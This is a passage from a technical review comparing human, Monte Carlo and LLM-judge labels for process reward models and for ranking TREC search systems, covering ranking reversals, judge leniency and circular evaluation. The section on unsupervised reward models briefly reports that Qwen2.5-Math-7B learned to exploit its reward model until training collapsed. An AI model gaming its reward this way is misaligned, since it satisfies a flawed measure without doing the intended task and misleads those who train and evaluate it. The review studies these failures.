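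### The Qwen team's experiment

In January 2025, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared all three kinds of label in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by Monte Carlo estimation and once with the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge. They trained one process reward model on each set of labels and a third on about 264,000 examples from PRM800K.

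The first test was Best-of-8 on seven sets of mathematics and science problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked the solution with the highest product of step scores. A pick counted as correct if its final answer was right, so the test labels came from a rule.

The second test uses human labels. *ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four sets of increasing difficulty. Annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as correct if they found no errors. A model has to do the same. The benchmark's F1 is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, rather than of precision and recall.

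| Training labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the three models in exactly opposite orders (Kendall's tau of −1). The most informative comparison is between the models trained on Monte Carlo labels and on the LLM judge's labels, because both learned from the same solutions and only the labelling differed. The model trained on the judge's labels trailed by 0.6 points on Best-of-8 but led by 6.4 on ProcessBench.

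Monte Carlo labels did not always help on Best-of-8. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on Math-Shepherd, a public set of 440,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels. That model came last on both tests, scoring 64.3% and 28.9.

### Easy problems and hard ones

The four parts of ProcessBench show where Monte Carlo labels fail.

| Training labels | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (competition problems) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
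| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| LLM judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

On GSM8K, the easiest part, the model trained on Monte Carlo labels beat the one trained on human labels. A good completer rarely fails eight times in a row on a school problem unless the step is wrong, so a label of 0 is strong evidence of an error. On olympiad problems, it may fail eight times from a correct step, and a model trained on such labels will learn to reject good reasoning. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels reported an error in 59% of the OlympiadBench solutions that people had judged fully correct, compared with 13% for the model trained on human labels and 3% for the one trained on the judge's labels.

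The model trained on the judge's labels was lenient instead. On GSM8K, it passed 99% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 44% of the flawed ones. The Math-Shepherd model was even more lenient on OlympiadBench, where it passed 94% of the correct solutions and located 7% of the errors. Monte Carlo labels can therefore make a model too strict or too lenient, depending on the completer and the problems.

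### How far to trust the reversal

The ranking on ProcessBench is solid, since the gaps between the models run from 6 to 16 points. The Best-of-8 ranking is much weaker. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels leads the one trained on human labels by only one point on average, and more than two thirds of that point comes from one of the seven problem sets, Minerva Math. The scores there were 41.9% and 37.1%, a difference of 13 answers out of 272. Without Minerva Math, the average lead falls to 0.4 points over the model trained on human labels and to about a quarter of a point over the one trained on the judge's labels.

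None of the three models beat taking the most common of the eight final answers, which scored 66.2% and needs no reward model. In the team's preliminary trials, hard Monte Carlo labels scored 65.5%, human labels 64.9% and soft Monte Carlo labels 64.4%, so soft labels showed no reversal against human ones.

The ranking can also depend on how step scores are combined into a solution score. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores, the PRM800K model beat the Math-Shepherd model by 64.9% to 64.3%. When they used only the last step's score, the Math-Shepherd model beat the PRM800K model by 65.4% to 64.7%. They argue that the last score suits Monte Carlo labels because it already estimates whether the whole solution will succeed. For example, a model trained on such labels might score the steps of one solution 0.3, 0.6 and 0.95 and those of another 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Multiplying gives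 the first solution 0.17 and the second 0.22, so the second is chosen even though the first is more likely to be correct by its last step.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) repeated Best-of-8 on three of the problem sets with three random seeds, scoring each solution by its last step. Ten process reward models, including several that Zhang and colleagues had tested, had average accuracies between 60.0% and 60.8%. On a single problem set, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across seeds was as high as 2.2 points, so a one-point lead on this test is not enough to rank two training targets.

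The comparison with human labels is also weak because PRM800K contains different solutions, covers only MATH problems and supplied less than a third as many examples. These disadvantages make the better ProcessBench result of the model trained on PRM800K more impressive, but they could also explain why it did slightly worse on Best-of-8.

The two tests also involve different tasks. Best-of-8 requires a model to rank eight solutions to one problem, while ProcessBench requires it to find an error within one solution. The reversal condition derived earlier assumes one set of test items with two sets of labels, so it does not strictly apply. In a cleaner test, people would check the steps of the solutions each model picked in Best-of-8.

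A later experiment gives firmer evidence. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained one model on a fifth of the human-labeled PRM800K and another on outcome labels, where every step in a solution gets the final answer's label. They tested both models with Best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, using solutions from six language models and N from 8 to 128. The model trained on outcome labels averaged 73.9% and the one trained on human labels 69.1%, but on ProcessBench the human-label model led by 56.6 to 37.6.

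The model trained on outcome labels scored higher with all six solution writers, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But much of the lead comes from one writer, a Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and without it the lead shrinks from 4.8 points to 2.5. On that writer's solutions, the model trained on human labels scored 46.0%, below the 51.6% from taking a single solution without selection. Reasoning models of this type often make a mistake and then correct it, but PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so they provide few examples of recovery for training. Gan and colleagues also scored each solution by its last step, which favours outcome labels, and the two training sets contained different solutions.

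### Right answers from wrong steps

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step. These are the disputed items here, because they pass a check of the final answer but fail a human check of the steps. They are common on hard problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, *ProcessBench* reports a process error in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Zhang and colleagues found the same rise with difficulty when they checked solutions from the model they used for Best-of-8.

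Suppose one of eight solutions reaches the right answer through an invalid step, and another reaches a wrong answer through a subtle error that neither of two reward models detects. The stricter model gives the first solution a low score for its invalid step and picks the second. The more lenient model misses both errors and may pick the first. If it does, the lenient model scores higher on best-of-8, although the strict model detected more of the errors in the reasoning.

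ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a correct answer but a wrong step. On these, the ranking of the Monte Carlo, judge and human-label models was the reverse of their Best-of-8 ranking. Averaged over the benchmark's four parts, the PRM800K model located the error 38.2% of the time and the Math-Shepherd model 3.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that in four public process reward models, the lowest step score fell on the last step, which usually states the final answer, in more than 40% of solutions. When a solution's score is the product or the minimum of its step scores, the lowest-scoring step largely decides whether the solution is chosen. They conclude that developers who optimise for Best-of-N produce models that act like outcome reward models. A model can do well on Best-of-N by predicting whether the final answer is correct, without learning to check the steps before it.

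### Consensus filtering and hard labels

As a remedy, the Qwen team kept a solution only if Monte Carlo estimation and the LLM judge agreed on where its first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this consensus filter. A model trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. At this scale, the filter therefore reduced the amount of training data needed but did not improve on the judge alone. The three models hardly differed on Best-of-8.

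Agreement between two labellers is useful when they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this with two completers on 50 PRM800K questions. The weak completer's labels were 78.2% accurate and the strong one's 83.4%, but the labels on which both agreed were 94.1% accurate. A weak completer rarely reaches the right answer from a wrong step, and a strong one rarely misses it from a correct step, so keeping only the labels on which they agree removes many errors of both kinds.

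Zhang and colleagues then compared hard and soft labels on a larger set of three million examples, which filtering cut to 1.5 million. The two performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better on both tests afterwards. According to the team, errors in the unfiltered labels had hidden the difference.

Soft labels usually preserve useful information, but here they measure how often continuations succeed rather than whether the step is correct. The step with three successes in eight may be correct, yet a soft label trains the model to score it at 0.375. Once the judge has also found no error in it, a label of 1 is the better target. Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 0.5, the soft label has a standard deviation of about 0.18.

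Requiring more successes for a hard label of 1 made the results worse on both tests. The best rule was to accept a step after a single success. This rule accepts more wrong steps, but it rejects fewer correct steps on hard problems.

### Repairing Monte Carlo labels

Ding and colleagues have since tried to repair Monte Carlo labels without a large judge. They divide a step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole question. If the completer solves a question half the time from scratch, three successes in eight from a given step yield 0.75, so the step has done little damage. If it solves the question 90% of the time, the same three successes yield 0.42, and the step looks suspicious. The method uses these corrected labels just before the apparent first error, where Monte Carlo estimation is least precise, and hard labels elsewhere. With completers of at most seven billion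 parameters, it raised the ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1.

Xie and colleagues targeted wrong steps that a continuation later repairs. They used a small language model to discount successful continuations that explicitly corrected the step. For the completer used in training, this raised the labels' agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%, but the student's ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 to 44.3. Removing this systematic error evidently mattered more than the small gain in label agreement would suggest.

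They then retrained the model several times, each time replacing the labels that its predictions strongly contradicted, which raised the score to 57.4. Best-of-8 accuracy also rose, from 71.5% with the original labels to 75.9%, about the same as majority voting (75.8%). Better labels raised both scores here, so raising one does not have to lower the other.

Self-labelling can also fail completely. Gan and colleagues let a model label the unlabelled steps in its training data whenever its prediction was at least 90% certain, and the model scored 2.1 on ProcessBench.

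The form of the reward model matters as well as its labels. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary classifier with a model that writes out an analysis before its verdict, both trained from the same seven-billion-parameter model. With standard hard labels, the classifier scored 38.9 on ProcessBench and the reasoning model scored 53.8. With labels that also took account of whether a step raised or lowered the chance of success, the classifier reached only 39.7, while the reasoning model reached 61.9. Testing only classifiers would therefore have hidden most of the benefit of the better labels.

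Gan and colleagues combined human step labels with outcome labels. Their model estimates the probability that each step breaks a valid argument and the probability that it repairs a broken one. Suppose the argument is valid with probability 0.9 before a step, and the step has a 0.1 chance of breaking it and a 0.3 chance of repairing it. The argument is valid afterwards with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. Human labels train these estimates at individual steps, and the outcome label applies only to the state after the last step.

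| Labels used in this model | Best-of-N accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human step labels only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 65.8 |

The reversal between human and outcome labels persists, but on ProcessBench the gap has shrunk from 19 points to 2. Much of the earlier gap therefore came from copying the final answer's label onto every step.

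Gadetsky and colleagues trained a process reward model on a language model's estimates, without human labels or known answers. The language model considered about 13 solutions together and estimated how plausible each position for the first error was. The reward model averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 when the same language model judged solutions one at a time. On Best-of-8 it scored 60.1%, nearly the same as the 60.0% from an otherwise identical model trained on PRM800K's human labels.

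The unsupervised model was also the safer reward for reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the human-label model as the only reward, Qwen learned to exploit it and training collapsed within 50 iterations. With the unsupervised model as the reward, training ran to the end. Gadetsky and colleagues argue that how well a reward model finds errors on ProcessBench is an incomplete guide to its usefulness. That is fair if the aim is correct final answers, which is what they graded the trained models on. But a student who wants to know where a proof went wrong needs a model that can find errors, which is what ProcessBench measures.

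### Has the gap to human labels closed?

On ProcessBench, the best models trained on synthetic step labels now score well above those trained on PRM800K.

| Source | Step labels used in training | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | A language model's estimates, no known answers | about 48 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Gan and colleagues | Human (a fifth of PRM800K) | 56.6 |
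| Xie and colleagues | Corrected Monte Carlo | 57.4 |
| Ding and colleagues | Corrected Monte Carlo | 59.1 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Monte Carlo, with a reasoning model | 61.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Consensus-filtered, 7 billion parameters | 73.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Consensus-filtered, 72 billion parameters | 78.3 |

The models in the table differ in size and starting point, so gaps of a few points mean little. Gan and colleagues remeasured the smaller consensus-filtered model and got 70.5, with nearly all of the drop on the MATH part.

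The fairest comparison is between the two Zhang models with seven billion parameters, which share a starting model. On ProcessBench, the model trained on filtered synthetic labels scored 17 points higher than the one trained on human labels. It also scored higher on Best-of-8, 67.6% to 64.9%, and beat majority voting, so this pair shows no reversal. It outscored its judge too, as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gets 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted to find errors itself.

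This result does not establish that synthetic labels are better than the same number of human labels. The filtered set was more than five times as large as PRM800K and covered a wider range of problems. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) attributes the PRM800K model's good score to the quality of its labels and the filtered model's higher score to the amount of data. But the two models also differed in label source, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. No model in these studies was trained on a human-labelled set as large and varied as the synthetic one.

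A specialised reward model may no longer be the best way to find errors. When Zhang and colleagues prompted OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, to check the solutions, it scored 87.9, almost ten points above the best model they trained. Newer reasoning models probably do better, which would also make them better judges for labelling training data.

Some of the remaining errors may come from different definitions of a wrong step. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a reward model on labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. These labels mark the first step without a proper justification, while ProcessBench's annotators counted a missing justification as an error only if it made the solution invalid. The trained model should therefore flag some true but unjustified steps before the step the annotators marked. At three successive points in training, it flagged a step too early in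 158, 236 and 379 solutions. The researchers suspect that the difference in definitions explains most of their model's shortfall on ProcessBench, but they have not yet checked the early flags by hand.

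## Search systems ranked by human and by model judgements

The experiments on process reward models compared a handful of models at a time. Search engine researchers have repeatedly compared whole rankings, often of dozens of systems, under human and synthetic labels. Most of these comparisons use data from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation campaign that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs every year.

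### From queries to a ranking of systems

TREC's organisers give every team the same queries and the same collection of passages, and each system returns a ranked list of passages for each query. The collections for the Deep Learning Track, which ran from 2019 to 2023, held between 8.8 million and 138 million passages, too many for people to judge. The organisers therefore pool the passages that the systems ranked highest, and people judge only those. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, point out that pooling assumes all effective systems will find similar relevant passages.

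Assessors give each pooled passage a relevance label: 0 for irrelevant, 1 for related, 2 for highly relevant and 3 for perfectly relevant. The usual score is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It divides each passage's label by log₂(position + 1), so passages further down the list count less, then adds up the results and divides this sum by the sum for the best possible order.

Suppose assessors have labelled three passages 3, 2 and 0, and a system lists them in the order 3, 0, 2. Its discounted sum is 3/1 + 0/1.58 + 2/2 = 4.00. The best order, 3, 2, 0, gives 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 0/2 = 4.26, so the system's NDCG is 4.00/4.26 = 0.94. If an LLM judge gives the irrelevant passage a 2 and agrees with the assessors on the other two, the same list gets a perfect 1. NDCG@10 counts only the first ten positions. Systems are ranked by their average score over all queries.

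The reversal condition derived earlier was for accuracy, which counts every disputed item equally. NDCG gives more weight to disputed passages near the top of a list. A system still gains from a change of labeller if it tends to rank the passages that the new labeller overrates near the top.

### The case for LLM labels

*Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) reviews how closely rankings from LLM labels match rankings from human ones. With GPT-3.5 as the labeller, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.86 for the systems submitted to the Deep Learning Track in 2021. UMBRELA, an open-source tool that prompts an OpenAI model for a label from 0 to 3, reached 0.87 to 0.94 on the five years of that track and 0.89 on a TREC track in 2024. When two sets of people labelled the same passages for an earlier TREC, tau between the resulting rankings was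 0.90. Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest a minimum of about 0.9 for replacing human labels, which UMBRELA often approaches or exceeds.

The individual labels agree much less than the rankings do. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reduced the labels to relevant or irrelevant and found a kappa of 0.42 to 0.50 between UMBRELA and TREC's assessors. The two sets of human labels at the earlier TREC had a kappa of only 0.52, yet they ranked the systems almost identically. A system's score averages over many passages and queries, so scattered disagreements largely cancel out.

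UMBRELA also tends to give higher relevance labels than human assessors do. On data from the track's first three years, it labelled about 15,000 passages irrelevant, compared with about 17,000 for the assessors, and 3,063 perfectly relevant, compared with 2,429. This raises systems' scores, but the ranking need not change if all scores rise by about the same amount.

Search systems may not benefit equally when model judges overrate passages. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with three to eight billion parameters as judges. When the only labels were relevant and irrelevant, the models overrated 19% to 45% of passages and underrated 2% to 11%. They tended to give a passage a lower label after another model shortened it without changing its meaning, so a system that returns short passages could lose points unfairly. The judges were about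 as confident in their wrong labels as in their right ones, so discarding uncertain labels would not have solved the problem. But these models are much smaller than those used at TREC.

How closely the rankings match also depends on the score used to rank the systems. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, the tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the assessors' was 0.85 to 0.95 for mean average precision (MAP), which takes account of all the relevant passages in a list. It was 0.77 to 0.87 for a score based only on the position of the first relevant passage, which can change a lot when one label changes.

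UMBRELA's developers concluded from the 2024 results that its labels can replace human labels for comparing systems and that having people help the LLM brings no obvious benefit. Their test used new queries, so the LLM could not have memorised the answers.

### Disagreement among the best systems

A researcher with a new method usually wants to know whether it beats the best existing systems. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) reanalysed the 2024 data and showed that a high tau over all systems gives little information about this.

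The share of pairs that two rankings order differently is (1 − tau) / 2. With 75 systems there are 2,775 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed on about 150 of them. When Clarke and Dietz removed the 15 weakest systems, tau fell to 0.84, which means disagreement on 8% of the remaining 1,770 pairs, or about 140. Pairs that included a weak system therefore made up about 1,000 of the original pairs but only about 10 of the disagreements. Including weak systems raises tau because almost any reasonable set of labels can identify them.

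Among the best 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, which means that UMBRELA's labels and the human labels ranked about a quarter of the pairs of systems in opposite orders. The system that came first with UMBRELA's labels came fifth with human labels, and the one that came first with human labels came sixth with UMBRELA's.

Some of this disagreement would occur with any two sets of labels, because the best systems have similar scores. People had also judged only 27 of the 301 queries, so the human ranking of the top systems is uncertain. The right comparison is the tau between two sets of human labels for the same 20 systems, which Clarke and Dietz did not have. Their result is enough to reject UMBRELA's labels as a substitute for these human labels when ranking the top systems, but it can't show how much of the difference UMBRELA caused.

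Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found similar problems across the five years of the Deep Learning Track. With NDCG, tau was between 0.80 and 0.90, but it fell to between 0.77 and 0.85 in a version that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. With average precision, it fell more, from 0.62–0.85 to 0.49–0.72. Some systems moved by more than 40 places.

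The researchers also tested whether differences between systems were statistically significant. When they used NDCG and equal numbers of queries, GPT-4's labels showed a significant difference for 36% to 67% of the system pairs where human labels showed none. A researcher relying on GPT-4's labels could therefore report an improvement that human labels would not support.

However, GPT-4 and the assessors had labelled different queries. A system may do better on one set of queries than on another regardless of who labels them, so two groups of people labelling different queries would also have disagreed. Without a comparison between two such groups, we cannot tell how many of the changes in rank or significance came from the labeller.

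### A ranking built from human labels

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) kept the queries and passages fixed and changed only the judge. It used the 43 queries from the 2019 track and the 54 from 2020. For each query, seven rankers based on language models reordered the 100 passages ranked highest by BM25, a standard formula based on matching words.

The researchers also built six artificial rankings, which they call oracles. The perfect oracle sorts the 100 passages by their human labels. The other five start from this order and swap passages near the top with passages near the bottom. One swaps the first passage with the last, and a milder version swaps the third with the third from last. Because the researchers know which passages they swapped, they can test whether a judge detects the damage.

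The following NDCG@10 scores are for the 2019 queries.

| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a trained ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Oracle with third passage swapped | 0.824 | 0.827 |
| Oracle with first passage swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

The perfect oracle leads the Gemini-based ranker by 14.5 points on human labels but trails it by 8.3 points on labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro. All seven LLM-based rankers beat all six oracles on Gemini's labels. On human labels, the perfect oracle and the three mildest variants beat all seven LLM-based rankers. Over all 14 rankings, tau was only 0.08 for the 2019 queries and 0.14 for the 2020 queries.

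The oracle is built from the same human labels used to score it, so it is guaranteed to do well. If an assessor mistakenly gave a useless passage a 3, the oracle puts that passage at the top and gets full credit for it. It scores below 1 only because BM25's 100 passages don't include all the best ones. A second group of assessors would disagree with some of the labels and give the oracle a lower score, but nobody collected a second set. The oracle's lead on human labels therefore overstates how much better people in general would find it.

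If Gemini and the assessors agreed on every label, no ordering of those 100 passages could beat the perfect oracle. The LLM-based rankers must therefore have gained their lead by giving higher positions to passages that Gemini rated more highly than the assessors did. The assessors may have underrated some of those passages.

Balog and colleagues conclude that LLM judges have a strong bias towards LLM-based rankers, but their experiment doesn't clearly show this bias among real systems. Of the 42 pairs that Gemini and the assessors ordered differently on the 2019 queries, 37 compare an oracle with a real ranker. Among the eight real systems, they disagreed on only two of 28 pairs, for a tau of 0.86. BM25, the only real system without a language model, gained 20.6 points when Gemini replaced the assessors, which is within the LLM-based rankers' range of 18.5 to 21.4. The rankers with scores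 close to 1 had less room to gain, so these results don't rule out a bias against BM25.

Gemini 1.5 Pro may favour rankers that use a Gemini model. On the 2020 queries, the ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash came third among the real systems on human labels, with a score of 0.699. The leader, which used Google's older FLAN-UL2, scored 0.718. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the Gemini-based ranker came first, by 0.933 to 0.917. The difference was statistically significant on Gemini's labels but not on human labels.

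The judges also had trouble with small differences. All the differences between the oracles were significant on human labels, but Gemini 1.5 Pro put three of the 15 pairs in the wrong order on the 2019 queries. For example, it scored the oracle with its first passage swapped above the one with its third passage swapped, even though swapping the first passage does more damage.

Balog and colleagues then tested whether LLM judges favour text written by an LLM. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, with equal numbers for each human label. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the rewritten passages no higher than the originals, and gave slightly more of them low labels. Rewriting the passages in the perfect oracle's lists also made no significant difference to their scores (0.868 against 0.883 for the originals in 2019, and 0.825 against 0.818 in 2020). The test covers only one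 pair of models and relies on earlier human checks that this kind of rewriting preserves relevance. But the rankers' advantage in the main experiment can't come from the writing, because every ranker ordered the same human-written passages.

### Circular evaluation

An LLM judge and an LLM-based ranker both estimate how relevant a passage is to a query. An evaluation becomes circular when the system under test has used the judge's estimates, or close copies of them. Dietz and colleagues compare this to defining BM25's top ten passages as the relevant ones, which would give BM25 a perfect score whatever it retrieved.

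If the judge overrates a passage that repeats the words of the query without answering it, a developer who sorts results with that judge will move the passage to the top. When the same judge then labels the results for evaluation, it overrates the passage again, so the system's score rises even though users now see a useless result first. A ranker trained on the judge's labels can learn the same error without calling the judge.

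Clarke and Dietz reordered every 2024 system's results by UMBRELA's labels, keeping the original order where labels were equal. This consistently improved the systems' scores on human labels, so UMBRELA is a useful ranker. They then graded the reordered results with the same UMBRELA labels.

| Systems compared | Tau, original results | Tau, results reordered by UMBRELA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
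| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five reordered systems, tau was −0.40, which means that UMBRELA's labels and the assessors' labels put seven of the ten pairs in opposite order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 on human labels.

The inflated scores are the strongest evidence here. They match the result for Balog and colleagues' oracle, which sorted passages by human labels and did best when graded with those same labels. Tau may also have fallen because sorting every system's results by the same labels makes the systems more alike. The twelve systems' human scores are only four points apart and there are only 27 judged queries, so the systems' order is uncertain under any labels.

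The simulation gave every system UMBRELA's exact labels, which a team entering the campaign would not have had. But Clarke's team had also submitted a real system designed to exploit the automatic evaluation. It pooled the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o judge them with a prompt from an earlier study, and then had GPT-4o compare the best passages in pairs to rank them. Although this only approximated UMBRELA's judgements, the system came 5th on UMBRELA's labels and 28th on human labels.

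Reordering results with an LLM does not always produce such a gap. When the same team reordered the organisers' baseline with another LLM prompt, the baseline rose from 9th to 4th on human labels and from 7th to 3rd on UMBRELA's, so the improvement in the automatic evaluation was real. But without the human labels, nobody could have distinguished this system's gain from the other system's inflated score.

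### Favouring related systems

Meng and colleagues tested a more direct form of circularity by turning eight rankers from three model families into judges. Each judge tended to give its highest scores to its own ranker and to others in its family. For instance, the judges based on RankLLaMA-7B and RankLLaMA-13B each put their own ranker first and the other second.

High agreement with people did not prevent this favouritism. The judges equalled or beat UMBRELA's agreement with human assessors in about 40% of comparisons, and ranked TREC's submitted systems about as well as UMBRELA in about half. A team could therefore check a judge against human labels, find a high tau, and still use that judge to grade the system it favours most.

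*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller preference. The study modelled the scores of systems in the 2023 track under human and GPT-4 labels, allowing for differences between queries and systems. GPT-4 labels raised NDCG by an estimated 0.21 at the model's baseline, but GPT-based systems gained only 0.02 more than traditional ones, a difference that could be due to chance. On MAP, their extra gain was a statistically significant 0.03. Systems that combined GPT with T5, an older Google model, lost 0.03 relative to traditional ones.

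Rahmani and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's labels distort absolute scores more than comparisons between systems. This fits the high overall correlations in other studies, though an advantage of 0.03 could still determine which of two closely scored systems ranks higher. The categories are also broad, so an average over all GPT-based systems could hide a strong effect in a few of them. For example, a system that uses GPT to expand a query may not share GPT-4's mistakes about which passages are relevant.

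Human labels can also favour some systems because of pooling, in which assessors judge only the passages that earlier systems ranked highly. A new ranker may find passages outside this pool, and evaluations usually count unjudged passages as irrelevant. Meng and colleagues found this problem with Rank1, a family of rankers that write out their reasoning before deciding. Assessors had judged only 71% to 88% of Rank1's top-ten passages, compared with at least 95% for the other two families. Rank1's low scores on human labels may therefore be partly due to missing labels.

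Balog and colleagues advise against using an LLM to label only the passages that lack human labels, although this would be cheap. A system with many such passages would get more of its labels from the LLM, which is the more lenient judge. They recommend using the same judge for every system in a comparison and having people check a representative sample. They see LLM judges mainly as a way to choose which systems deserve a human evaluation.

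Dietz and colleagues, whose views on LLM judges range widely, accept LLM labels in research if researchers have recently validated the judge against real users' judgements and can show that it did not influence the systems under test. The second condition is becoming harder to meet as more search systems use LLMs. Microsoft, which has reportedly used LLM labels for its Bing search engine since late 2022, regularly compares them with labels from trained assessors. These human checks are especially important because Microsoft also retrains parts of Bing on LLM labels.

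### Rankers trained on LLM labels

Training on LLM labels can still produce a ranker that people would judge better. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compares LLM labels with clicks, the usual cheap source of training data for search engines. Clicks come from people, but this report doesn't count them as human labels, because a user who clicks on a result hasn't judged its relevance. A result's position on the page also affects how many clicks it gets.

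The researchers took about 260,000 queries each from the logs of two Chinese search engines, Sogou and Baidu. They had Qwen2.5-32B label the results, then trained the same ranking model on either Qwen's labels or the clicks. They tested the resulting rankers on human labels, using NDCG@10 as the metric.

| Search engine | Queries | Trained on clicks | Trained on LLM labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
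| Sogou | All | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Sogou | Frequent | 0.947 | 0.945 |
| Sogou | Rare | 0.847 | 0.853 |
| Baidu | All | 0.606 | 0.631 |
| Baidu | Frequent | 0.627 | 0.620 |
| Baidu | Rare | 0.571 | 0.621 |

The ranker trained on LLM labels was better overall, but the one trained on clicks was slightly better on frequent queries. That advantage is much larger if only the first result counts. By that measure, the ranker trained on clicks scored 0.92 on Sogou's frequent queries, and the one trained on LLM labels scored 0.83. A search engine already returns mostly relevant pages for a popular query, so the best result depends more on a page's quality and authority. Clicks partly reflect these qualities, while Qwen's labels mainly reflected whether the text matched the query.

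Qwen's labels agreed better with human labels when it was given all the results for a query at once than when it was given one result at a time. The labels made all at once also produced a better ranker, so in this case agreement with human labels was a good guide to which labels to train on. They also cost less, at about $49 instead of $333 for the Sogou data.

The ranker trained on Qwen's labels scored higher on the human test than Qwen's own labels did (0.882 against 0.866). Some students also outperformed their teachers in earlier experiments. But part of the difference here may come from ties, since Qwen gives many results the same label and the ranker gives each one a separate score.

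The study didn't train a ranker on human labels, so it doesn't show whether human labels would have worked even better. It also reports no scores on LLM test labels, which are needed to calculate how much of a gain measured on synthetic labels remains on human labels.

### When a model also writes the questions

Companies often have no labelled queries for their own documents, so they ask an LLM to write both the questions and the answers. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested this practice for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system has a retriever, which searches for relevant text, and a generator, a language model that uses the text to write an answer. They compared about 100 human-written questions with 100 written by GPT-4o on each of four datasets, two of them public and two from the software company Pega.

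The first experiment kept the generator fixed and varied how much text the retriever supplied. The human and synthetic tests mostly ranked the four settings alike. The average tau was 0.84 for answers scored with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference answer, and 0.67 with two other measures of similarity. The second experiment kept the retriever fixed and compared up to five generators. The two tests often disagreed, and tau was negative for some datasets and measures.

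The first result is weaker than it looks, because supplying more text usually helped on both tests, which made the order easy to find. With only four systems, a random ranking also has a one in six chance of a tau of at least 0.67, although agreement across several datasets is less likely to be luck. Even in this experiment, the rankings barely agreed on whether the retriever puts the useful text first, with an average tau of only 0.08. GPT-4o's questions could usually be answered from a single piece of text, while most sets of human questions needed more.

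The questions, as well as the labels, must have contributed to the disagreement about generators, because it also appeared on measures that don't use the reference answers. GPT-4o's questions were generally more specific than those of real users, and that may suit some generators better than others. GPT-4o was also one of the generators tested, so the synthetic test may have favoured its style.

Dietz and colleagues describe a case at the design company Canva in which synthetic queries caused fewer problems. Canva wanted to test a search tool for private files, which its developers are not allowed to read. An LLM invents a file, a query from a user trying to find it again, and other files that resemble the first to varying degrees. The correct answer is known in advance, so nobody has to judge relevance. The search system also contained no LLM that could share the labeller's mistakes. Canva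 uses this test to reject bad changes early, then tries the remaining ones on real users. It sees no need for people in the first stage as long as the synthetic results point in the same direction as the later tests on users.

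## Preference labels from people and from models

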